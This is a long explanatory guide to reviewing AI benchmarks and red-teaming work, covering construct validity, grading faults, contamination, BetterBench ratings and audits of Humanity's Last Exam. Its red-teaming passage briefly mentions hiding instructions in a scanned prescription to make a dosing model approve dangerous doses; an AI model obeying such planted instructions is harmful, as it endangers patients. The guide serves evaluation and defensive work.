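# How to judge AI benchmarks and red-teaming work: what a competent reviewer must know

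## What a reviewer of AI evaluations has to judge

An AI evaluation is an organised test of what an AI system can do, or of what it will do given the chance. Developers publish evaluation results when they release a model, companies consult them before buying one, and governments increasingly rely on them when writing rules. Benchmarks and red teaming are the two best-known kinds of evaluation.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses, so that people can compare systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in which the model receives reported faults from popular Python projects. A repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The score is the share of faults that the model repairs.

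Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system behave harmfully, in order to find its weaknesses. The practice began in military war games and reached AI through cybersecurity, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts. Few people in AI had heard of it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a mass exercise. Microsoft's red team, which has attacked more than 100 of the company's products, writes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the aim is to go beyond benchmarks of the model alone and imitate real attacks on the whole product. Not everyone uses the term that way. The practitioners in *Organization Matters* (2025) ranged from contractors who simulated technical attacks to people who looked for harmful text and likened the job to content moderation. So "we red-teamed the model"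 means very little without a threat model, which is a statement of who attacks, by what means and for what purpose.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, defines evaluation as whatever people use "for making evaluative claims" about AI systems, which is broad enough to cover both benchmarks and red-teaming. A test result is meant to support a claim such as "this model can check prescriptions", and the reviewer has to decide whether it does.

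### From a claim to a score and back

Suppose a company sells a language model to pharmacies and claims that it can check medicine doses. To test this claim, the company must first decide which property to measure, called the construct. It chooses skill at working out the correct dose from a prescription and a patient's details. Nobody can observe a skill directly, so the company writes 200 items, each describing a patient and a drug and asking for the dose in milligrams. A pharmacist records the correct answers in an answer key.

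A program called the harness then sends each item to the model and stores the response. If the model could also search a drug database, more software, called the scaffold, would have to manage that tool, and the score would reflect the model and scaffold together. The grader is the person or program that decides whether a response is correct. Here it is a short script that finds the last number in the response and compares it with the key. To grade longer written advice, the company would need a person or a second language model, called an LLM judge. The script marks 170 of the 200 responses correct. The company reports a score of 85% and announces that the model checks doses with 85% accuracy.

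Every link in that chain can break while the 85% stays exactly where it is.

| Link | What went wrong | What is true behind the 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to construct | Pharmacists want the model to spot somebody else's wrong dose, but the items ask for a fresh calculation | Nobody knows how well it spots mistakes |
| Construct to items | None of the 200 patients is a child | Nobody knows how well it doses children |
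| Answer key | The pharmacist entered 12 wrong answers, and the model had all 12 right | 182 of 200 correct, or 91% |
| Items and training data | 100 items had stood on a public website, and the model trained on them; it got 98 of those right and 72 of the rest | 72% on problems new to it |
| Responses | The harness cut off 20 long responses before they reached a number | 170 of the 180 complete responses correct, or 94% |
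| Grader | The script ignores units and accepted 14 answers in grams instead of milligrams | 156 of 200 correct, or 78%, with 14 thousandfold overdoses |

The leaked items are a case of contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data. Contamination and the careless script raise the score, while the faulty key and the cut-off responses lower it, so a reviewer cannot correct for faults by simply subtracting a few points. Faults can also offset each other. If the company's evaluation has both the 12 bad key entries and the 14 unit errors, the true count is 170 + 12 − 14 = 168, or 84%. This is only one point below the reported 85%, even though 26 of the 200 answers were graded incorrectly.

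Errors like these occur in real tests. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Opus 4.5, was marked as failing an item about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the item's writer had foreseen. A reader would have to check the transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did on that item, to discover the error.

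A red-teaming exercise has the same links. Suppose the company hires five people to make the model approve dangerous doses. They pursue 40 harmful goals, the grader judges that they achieved 6, and the company reports an attack success rate of 15%. If the five only typed into a chat window, while a real attacker could hide instructions in a scanned prescription, the 15% doesn't measure the risk the pharmacies care about. If they had achieved none of the 40, the company would have a null result, which could mean that the model is robust or that the testers didn't try hard enough. The effort testers put into drawing out a behaviour, or a model's best performance, is called elicitation, and a null result after weak elicitation is weak evidence that the model is robust.

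### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much a score stays the same when someone repeats the evaluation. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use, divides reliability into stability over time, equivalence between versions of the test, and internal consistency, which is whether the parts of the test measure the same thing. Construct validity is how well the score serves as evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. Social scientists use several separate lines of evidence to assess it.

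Suppose the company runs its 200 items five times and gets 85, 84, 86, 85 and 85%. The score is stable even though the script ignores units, because it makes the same mistake every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states the general rule that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, since a benchmark can keep reproducing the same score while leaving out half of what it should cover. If the scores were instead 85, 61, 93, 70 and 78%, no single run would be worth quoting, however well the items were chosen.

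Reliability is also much easier to demonstrate than validity, because it takes repeated runs, which require money but little thought. Demonstrating validity takes an argument about pharmacies, patients and errors. A paper can therefore report repeated runs and narrow error bars and look rigorous without addressing what it measured.

Authors differ on which problems belong to reliability and which to validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts contamination, the gaming of scores and annotators' mistakes as problems of reliability. Whether that is right depends on the kind of repetition meant. A contaminated score will pass a test of stability, which repeats the same items, because the model has memorized the answers, but it will fail a test of equivalence, which uses newly written items (98 against 72 in the dose example). Under either usage,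 the paper's larger point holds that a reliable benchmark is only a means to learning about mathematical reasoning or dosing.

### Why the test comes before its results

A reviewer has to judge whether a test's score could support the claim, whatever the score turned out to be, and separately what the result implies, such as what a score of 85% means for a pharmacy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators must validate their instruments before they use the measurements, and they borrow a framework from political science to guide that validation. The framework starts from a background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, build instruments that fit it, and apply them to get measurements.

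Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The researchers pick the groups, list linguistic patterns that count as demeaning (such as likening a group to an animal or a disease), have annotators count the patterns in a system's output, and add up the counts. A colleague might object to the definition because the list leaves out common slurs, or to the instrument because the annotators cannot agree on what an animal comparison is. Neither objection depends on how much demeaning text the system produced, so the researchers can settle both before they see any results.

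Reviewers should judge whether a benchmark measures what it claims to before they see the results, because the results cannot settle that question. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure something abstract, indirectly and with no definite metric. You can check a kitchen scale with a known weight, but there is no equivalent check for a test of skill at drug dosing. Comparing benchmarks with each other is also of limited help. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks, found that safety benchmarks assigned the same concept often agree only weakly on how they rank models, and reviewers cannot tell from the scores alone which benchmark, if any, is right. Reviewers who have already seen a result they like are also less willing to find out that it means nothing.

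Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument is valid only for a particular use. One that works in one context may fail in another, so someone has to check its validity again each time. The dose benchmark might be good evidence for an adult ward and useless for a children's clinic, so a reviewer can't judge whether it is a good benchmark without knowing where it will be used.

### Who does the reviewing

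Conference reviewers decide which benchmarks are published, and so which ones other researchers adopt. NeurIPS now asks authors in its evaluations track to state which claims their work supports, under what assumptions and within what limits. Funders decide whether to pay for building or maintaining a benchmark. Outside auditors often use an existing benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that they record what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, how accurate that claim is, and how the measurement relates to the purpose of the audit.

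Business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators also use evaluation reports, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute. So do people who read the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These readers can rarely run tests themselves, so they have to judge an evaluation from what the developer chose to disclose.

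For officials, judging evaluations has legal stakes. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for such models also requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. An official who misjudges a test may approve a dangerous model on weak evidence or discard sound evidence that may be hard to replace.

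Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discussed the shortcomings of benchmarks, and sorted the complaints into nine groups. Some concern the test itself: badly collected or undocumented data, scores that do not measure what they are supposed to measure, a narrow concentration on English text, and benchmarks so old that new models score close to the maximum. Others concern the people involved, who feel commercial pressure to post high scores, game the results, adopt a benchmark because a famous paper used it, or forget the setting in which people will use the system. The last group covers risks that nobody has yet thought to test for. In one example, an image classifier had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs, so it seemed to detect collapsed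 lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Its performance dropped by over 20% once researchers removed the images with drains. The review shows the range of faults but not how common they are, because the team started from well-cited critiques and followed citations from there. It also does not cover red teaming.

### The order of checks

An evaluation can fail in many ways, so the order in which a reviewer checks for problems matters. The following order is workable, with the dose benchmark as the example.

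1. Has anyone already audited, corrected or withdrawn this benchmark?
2. Does the construct match the claim, and do the items cover the construct? (Spotting errors or calculating doses? Any children?)
3. Are the items clear and the answers in the key correct?
4. Does the grader accept right answers and reject wrong ones, units included?
5. Did the harness let the model finish, with suitable settings and enough elicitation, and had the model seen the items before?
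6. Are there enough items and repeated runs to support the difference that the authors report?

Before reaching a verdict on red teaming, the reviewer also compares the threat model with the attacks the testers tried, checks what counts as a success in the attack success rate and, for any null result, asks whether the method could have found the behaviour.

The order puts quick checks that could void the whole result ahead of slow ones. Suppose that reading 20 items with their answers takes two hours and has a 10% chance of exposing a fatal fault, while re-running the entire benchmark takes 40 hours and has a 20% chance of exposing a different one. A reviewer who reads first, and stops if the fault is fatal, spends an average of 2 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 hours. Re-running first takes an average of 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 41.6 hours, even though the re-run is more likely to find a fatal fault. If the chances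 are independent, a reviewer saves the most time by starting with the check that has the highest chance of voiding the result per hour of work, which is 5% for the reading and 0.5% for the re-run. These numbers are invented, but the real difference in time between the two checks is often at least that large.

Later checks also depend on earlier ones. If a grading script confuses grams with milligrams, a re-run reproduces the wrong score, and a confidence interval around that score does not reveal the error. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for people who run evaluations follows much the same order. It starts with the purpose and the construct, and advises small trial runs to catch bugs before paying for a full run.

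Reviewers should not follow the list rigidly, because sometimes a result is odd enough that they should go straight back to the items. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails the same task on all 100 attempts, the task is most likely broken.

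## Finding earlier papers, repositories and audits

A reviewer can usually find out in an afternoon whether anyone has already audited, corrected or withdrawn a benchmark.

A reviewer starts with the original paper, because later papers that use a benchmark often leave out what its makers meant to measure and how they chose the items. The versions and the change log come next, because corrections can change scores. Suppose the company in the dose example corrects the 12 wrong answers in its key and publishes a second version, which raises the score for the same responses from 85% to 91%. If a rival reports 88% on the second version, a reader who has seen only the old score will think the rival's model is three points better, when it is three points worse. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) advises benchmark developers to mark even small fixes, such as removing a faulty prompt,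 with a new version of the task.

The issue tracker, the public page where users report faults, often contains complaints that nobody has written up. Each complaint is only a lead until the reviewer has checked the item it describes. The reviewer then searches for audits, which have found faults even in prominent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Rival benchmarks for the same construct are also worth finding, because their rankings may disagree.

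The current best score comes last because interpreting it requires knowing the version and the error rate. It shows whether the benchmark is close to saturation, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes as frontier models quickly reaching near-perfect scores. A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless model scores about 94%, and three models at 92, 93 and 94% may differ mainly in how they respond to the faulty items.

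### Repositories and reading lists

Several groups maintain shared code for running benchmarks. Inspect Evals is a collection of benchmarks written for Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a harness that runs many academic benchmarks on language models. Reviewers can use both to repeat somebody's result. HELM, a Stanford project, runs many models under the same conditions and publishes the prompts and responses, so a reviewer can read what a model wrote without paying to run it. Before using any of them, the reviewer should check when the code last changed and which version of the benchmark items it loads, since two implementations of one benchmark can produce different scores.

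A benchmark's inclusion in a repository is not an endorsement. Reuel and colleagues point out that the Inspect repository included both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, although they had scored GPQA twice as high as MMLU.

Item-by-item results are rarer than aggregate scores and more useful for finding faults. Stanford AIMS Lab has published a grid of results for 19 models on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with 39% of the cells filled. The questions to read first are those that every strong model gets wrong.

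Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, publishes an annotated reading list for people who work on evaluations. Because such lists are long, a reviewer can start with a paper on measurement, such as Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 psychology paper on construct validity, from which Reuel and colleagues take their definition. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by Biderman and colleagues, covers the practical side of running tests, and Reuel and colleagues base their advice to repeat each evaluation on it. The reviewer should also read at least one full audit to see what faults look like in actual items. For red teaming, Microsoft's account of attacking its own products is a good start.

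### What BetterBench measures

Reuel and colleagues developed 46 criteria for rating benchmarks. They based the criteria on a review of the benchmarking literature, including work on transistors, bioinformatics and environmental quality, and on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Each criterion is a practice within a developer's control that they and the interviewees agreed was good.

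The criteria are grouped by stage of a benchmark's life cycle. Fourteen concern design, such as whether the developers define the capability they test, involve domain experts and report how well humans and random guessing do. Implementation criteria include working evaluation code, a script that reproduces the published results, and measures against contamination. Documentation criteria include limitations, licences and statistical significance, and maintenance criteria include whether anyone still checks the code and answers complaints. The last stage, retirement, has no criteria because nobody can assess the retirement of a benchmark still in use. The team also left out some questions that depend on context or are hard to verify from outside, including how easily a developer could game the benchmark.

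At least two authors examined each benchmark and agreed on a score for every criterion: 15 points for fully meeting it, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 for not mentioning it or meeting it. They averaged the scores within each stage and considered an average of 10 or more reasonably good. They rated 24 benchmarks, 16 for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) and 8 for other AI systems.

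The average scores were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and four more had a script that reproduced only some of them. For 14 benchmarks, the developers had neither run the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, so users couldn't tell real differences between models from noise. MMLU scored lowest, with a weighted average of 5.5 compared with 11.0 for GPQA, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported results on both for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini without mentioning the difference in quality.

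These ratings are a good guide to whether a benchmark will be usable, but a poor one to whether it measures what it claims to. Reuel and colleagues say that construct validity was beyond their scope because judging it would take experts in each field. The ratings also weight all criteria equally, so a benchmark could score 0 for defining the capability, 0 for explaining how the tasks relate to it, and 15 on each of the other 12 design criteria, and still average 12.9 for design. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could game the ratings by meeting the easy criteria, but argue that even this would leave a better benchmark than one that met none.

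Another limit is that the raters used only what the developers had published. If an outside team showed that a third of a benchmark's answers were wrong, the benchmark's score would stay the same until the developers responded. A high rating therefore can't replace a search for audits.

The BetterBench assessments are on a public website, where developers can submit new benchmarks and anyone who disagrees with a rating can ask for it to be reconsidered. In September 2026 its home page still gave the size of the collection as 24 benchmarks, the same as in 2024. A reviewer should therefore treat a rating as a record of the benchmark when someone assessed it, and should not infer anything from the lack of a newer rating.

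### A search on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, shows how much a search can turn up. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, when leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

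Contributors had to test each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, before submitting it. They could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, which went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The organisers did not expect these reviewers to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes.

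A reviewer should read the first scores with this procedure in mind. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, tested only on the text questions, got 8.5% and 13.4%. The questions were chosen partly because GPT-4o and o1 had failed them, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used in the selection. The scores are therefore not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 knew more than o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design.

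The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors try 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. The models fail nearly all of those 50, because the filter marks their correct answers wrong. If the models also fail 14% of the 950 sound questions, 133 of those pass the filter, and 50 of the 183 questions that pass are faulty. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 27% before human review. These rates are invented, but the 18% of questions that pass in this example is close to the 13,000 in 70,000 that passed the real filter.

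#### The audit and the reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the team checked 321 text-only questions with its own search agent and independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the requirement that models fail each question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

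In September 2025, Phan and colleagues revised their preprint and added their own audits. They had experts check 300 questions, fixed or removed others with similar problems, and then checked a fresh 300. They estimated the expert disagreement rate at 15.4% for the whole public set, and at about 18% in a separate check of biology, chemistry and health. A reviewer who missed this revision would write that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers are wrong.

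Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for counting a question as disputed. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question's author reply to objections. When they counted every question to which even one expert objected, their 18% rose to 25%. They defend the stricter rule by pointing to cases where only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. That is a fair point, although authors who stand to gain from an accepted question are not neutral. Some questions also draw on the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can hardly check. On either count, too many answers are disputed for a lead of a few points to support a claim about chemistry.

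In January 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published the Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) benchmark in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The published version dropped the preprint's description of HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". It also added margins of error and listed models released after HLE separately, because their developers had access to the questions. GPT-5 scored highest among those models, with 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7.

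#### The revised benchmark

A month later, a team at Alibaba published a much larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Of the 2,500 questions, the team accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. In the first round, outside experts judged each question, leading models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts decided whether to accept it unchanged. Two independent groups of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty questions.

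One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept a draft if both models are the same. The original answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that applied the algorithm correctly would have been marked wrong.

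The team tested eight models on the text questions before and after revision, and published the results for seven. The last column covers only the items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | Original HLE (%) | HLE-Verified (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on changed items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 | 48.2 | 7.78 | 29.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 | 46.8 | 7.85 | 30.13 |
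| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 | 43.3 | 9.95 | 38.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00 | 38.8 | 8.80 | 33.96 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.00 | 38.2 | 8.20 | 34.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90 | 36.4 | 11.50 | 39.58 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.94 | 29.0 | 9.06 | 34.82 |

The revision leaves the models' ranking unchanged but alters the gaps between them. Claude Opus 4.5 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.1 points on the original and by 2.4 after revision. The revision also weakens the first paper's finding that models are badly overconfident, because some of that overconfidence came from grading correct answers against a wrong key. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of how far its stated confidence departs from its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

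The table can also be used to estimate the share of items that changed, a calculation the paper does not spell out. Only changed items should affect the overall score, so the share is the overall gain divided by the gain on changed items. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the result is the same for four of the other models. So the team altered the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text items. Not all of these had wrong answers, since some edits only repaired notation. The result is 24% for Qwen and 29% for DeepSeek, and for these two the gains in the paper's prose differ from those in its table by about 0.7 points, which suggests an error in one or the other.

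The new answers also call for caution. After revision, Grok 4.1 scores 43% on the changed items and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the rest. The difference may arise because easy questions with wrong keys passed the original filter. But the team also used models' answers as evidence during the revision, so the new key may favour answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues report that human experts always made the final decisions. To find out which explanation is right, a reviewer would have to work through a sample of the revised items. The team's employer also makes the Qwen models, although Qwen's gain is unremarkable.

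These February 2026 scores are already old because newer models have appeared. The HLE team keeps updated results on the benchmark's website and has announced HLE-Rolling, a version it will keep correcting and extending. A reviewer should note the date and version next to any "best score".

### How the record changes a review

Suppose a developer submits a paper reporting that its new model scores 45% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), against 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and concluding that the new model is better at chemistry. A reviewer who hasn't looked into HLE might ask for error bars and recommend acceptance.

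Someone who knows the record would first ask which version of HLE produced the 45%. If it was HLE-Verified, the right comparison is Gemini 3 Pro's score on that version, which is higher at 48.2%. Only 7% of HLE's questions, about 175, are about chemistry, so the overall score is very weak evidence for the claim. They would ask for the chemistry results alone, on vetted questions. Since the questions have been public since January 2025, they would also ask how the developer kept them out of the training data, and whether HLE's makers could run the model on their private questions.

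## Testing whether a benchmark measures what it claims

After learning a benchmark's history, a reviewer needs to compare the claim with the test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces this comparison to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the evaluators test, and do the two match?

A high score on GPQA, a respected set of graduate-level science questions, shows that a model can pick correct answers to hard science questions. People also cite it as proof that the model can reason, but the model could get the same score by reasoning, by recalling something similar or by ruling out the weak options. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to claims of general reasoning that rest on exam questions. Such claims need further evidence.

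### Seven kinds of validity

Psychologists worked out what counts as that evidence for tests of traits such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists seven kinds of validity that bear on construct validity. The table applies them to the dose benchmark.

| Kind | What it means | Evidence that would show it | Question for the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a reasonable test of the construct | Pharmacists read 20 items and recognise their own work | Who in the field read the items, and what did they object to? |
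| Content | The items cover every important part of the construct | A list of dosing tasks, including children and kidney disease, with the number of items on each | Which parts of the construct have no items? |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same construct | A rival dosing test ranks models in much the same order | Which rival tests did you run, and on how many models? |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of different constructs | A general arithmetic test ranks the models differently | Could a test of something simpler produce your ranking? |
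| Criterion | Scores agree with a measure that people already trust | Scores match senior pharmacists' verdicts on how the same models handle real prescriptions | What outside measure did you compare with, and why trust it? |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | Models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in a hospital six months later | Which later result did the score forecast, and how closely? |
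| Ecological | The test resembles the setting of use | Items include scanned prescriptions and missing details | How do your items, tools and users differ from those in practice? |

Many textbooks treat predictive validity as criterion validity in which the criterion is measured later. Face validity is the easiest to show and the weakest, since a test can look right to experts and still measure the wrong skill. Ecological validity can fail for reasons unrelated to the test items. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) examines one such reason, the difference between the programming interface through which evaluators usually test a model and the chat window in which most people use it.

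Researchers usually measure convergent and discriminant validity with the Spearman correlation, which compares how two benchmarks rank the same models. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on the dose benchmark and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a rival benchmark. Four of them move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks like good convergent evidence, although with only five models, chance alone produces a correlation at least that high one time in fifteen. If a test of plain arithmetic also correlates at 0.8 with the dose benchmark, there is no discriminant evidence, and the benchmark may only be testing arithmetic.

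### What the authors of 445 benchmarks reported

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark papers supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut them further to 522. A team of 29 experts, each assigned papers in their own area, read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then answered a standard set of questions about each benchmark's construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

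| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Chose items only because they were easy to obtain (convenience sampling) | 12.3% |
| Combined convenience sampling with another method | 27.0% |
| Sampled at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
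| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar constructs | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Only about 41% of all the benchmarks rest on an agreed definition, because 78.2% define the construct and 52.2% of those definitions are widely agreed. Adding the two rows on convenience sampling shows that 39.3% relied on it at least in part. The 53.4% is a generous count, because the experts treated a paper as offering evidence even if it only suggested that its design captured users' intentions better.

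People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, and a benchmark for it has to choose a definition. A contested definition therefore isn't always the authors' fault, but a reviewer should object when they choose one without saying so.

The survey leaves out benchmarks published in specialist journals and those that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most quoted ones. It counts obscure and famous benchmarks equally and, like the BetterBench ratings, records only what authors wrote. Despite these limits, nearly all the papers had a weakness in at least one area, even though they had passed review at the field's best conferences.

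### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist, for people who build benchmarks. A reviewer can also use the recommendations as questions to ask about a benchmark.

1. Define the phenomenon. Authors should say what the construct includes and excludes, and measure its parts separately. Where nobody agrees on a definition, they can at least say what doesn't count: repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.
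2. Measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. About a fifth of the benchmarks demand answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model can fail at the format while knowing the answer. Authors can test the formatting skill on its own or allow retries.
3. Construct a representative dataset. The writers of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, choose numbers that make for easy arithmetic. A model's score on AIME problems therefore says little about how it would cope with large numbers.
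4. Acknowledge the limitations of reused data. Of the 445 benchmarks, 42.6% took items from earlier ones. Their authors should report what was wrong with the original and how scores on the two versions compare.
5. Prepare for contamination. Authors should keep some items private and check whether models have already seen the rest.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, including a justification for the number of items.
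7. Conduct an error analysis. If most failures come from the skill that the authors set out to test, the benchmark is probably measuring it. If a dosing model mostly fails because it misreads abbreviations, the benchmark needs repair.
8. Justify construct validity. Authors should explain each step from the definition to the tasks and the scoring, and discuss what they gave up along the way.

Bean and colleagues then apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that models solve in words and numbers. GSM8K does well on several counts. Its makers defined what they were testing, wrote new problems and explained how these differed from earlier collections. They also saw that arithmetic mistakes could hide good reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculator into the benchmark so that every model had the same help.

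GSM8K is weaker on error analysis, which its makers skipped, and on contamination. Models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind written by other researchers, probably because the models had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems, and doubt only the broader claim that it tests "logical reasoning".

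### Comparing models with people

About a third of the benchmarks came with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. A baseline helps readers interpret a model's percentage score, but it can also lead people to claim that the model is better than a professional. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that "superhuman" on many benchmarks means only that the model beat the average human score.

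Suppose the company in the dose example reports that its model scores 91% and pharmacists 88%. The reviewer needs to know who the pharmacists were, how many took part and under what conditions. If they had 90 seconds per item and no reference book, 88% is a fair baseline for a quiz but doesn't show how well they would do at work. With their usual reference book and enough time, the same pharmacists might score 97%, which would put them ahead of the model.

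The size of the errors matters as well as the error rate, because pharmacists who get 12% of the items wrong through bad rounding are safer than a model whose answers are off by a factor of a thousand on 9%.

Exams designed for people assume that a person who can work out a dose can normally still do it when the question is reworded, so examiners ask it only once. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, which is why Bean and colleagues recommend including reworded items. A model and a pharmacist who score equally on one wording may score very differently on another.

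### The BBQ bias test

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) has face validity but fails a harder test. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, it is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* used a sample of 200 of its 58,492 items. Each item describes a short scene and asks a question with three possible answers. Two name a person or group, and the third is that the scene doesn't give enough information.

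In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. Nothing in the scene settles it, so the correct answer is "not answerable". A model that picks John seems to be relying on a stereotype.

But a model might also pick John because it didn't notice that the scene leaves the question open. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the study, describes the opposite case in TecnoAndroid's *Benchmark IA sotto accusa*, an Italian press report. A biased model that recognises a trick question will choose the neutral answer and pass. An invented example with 100 ambiguous items shows how this affects the scores.

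| | "Not answerable" | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Model B | 70 | 15 | 15 | 70% |

Accuracy makes Model A look fairer than Model B, even though A follows the stereotype every time it gives a definite answer and B shows no leaning. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts BBQ for Filipino, explains that low accuracy need not mean bias, because accuracy doesn't record which wrong answer the model chose. BBQ therefore has a second measure, the bias score, which takes this into account. For items whose scene contains the answer, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of the model's answers that are biased, so it is −1 if none are biased and 0 if half are. Ambiguous items have their own formula.

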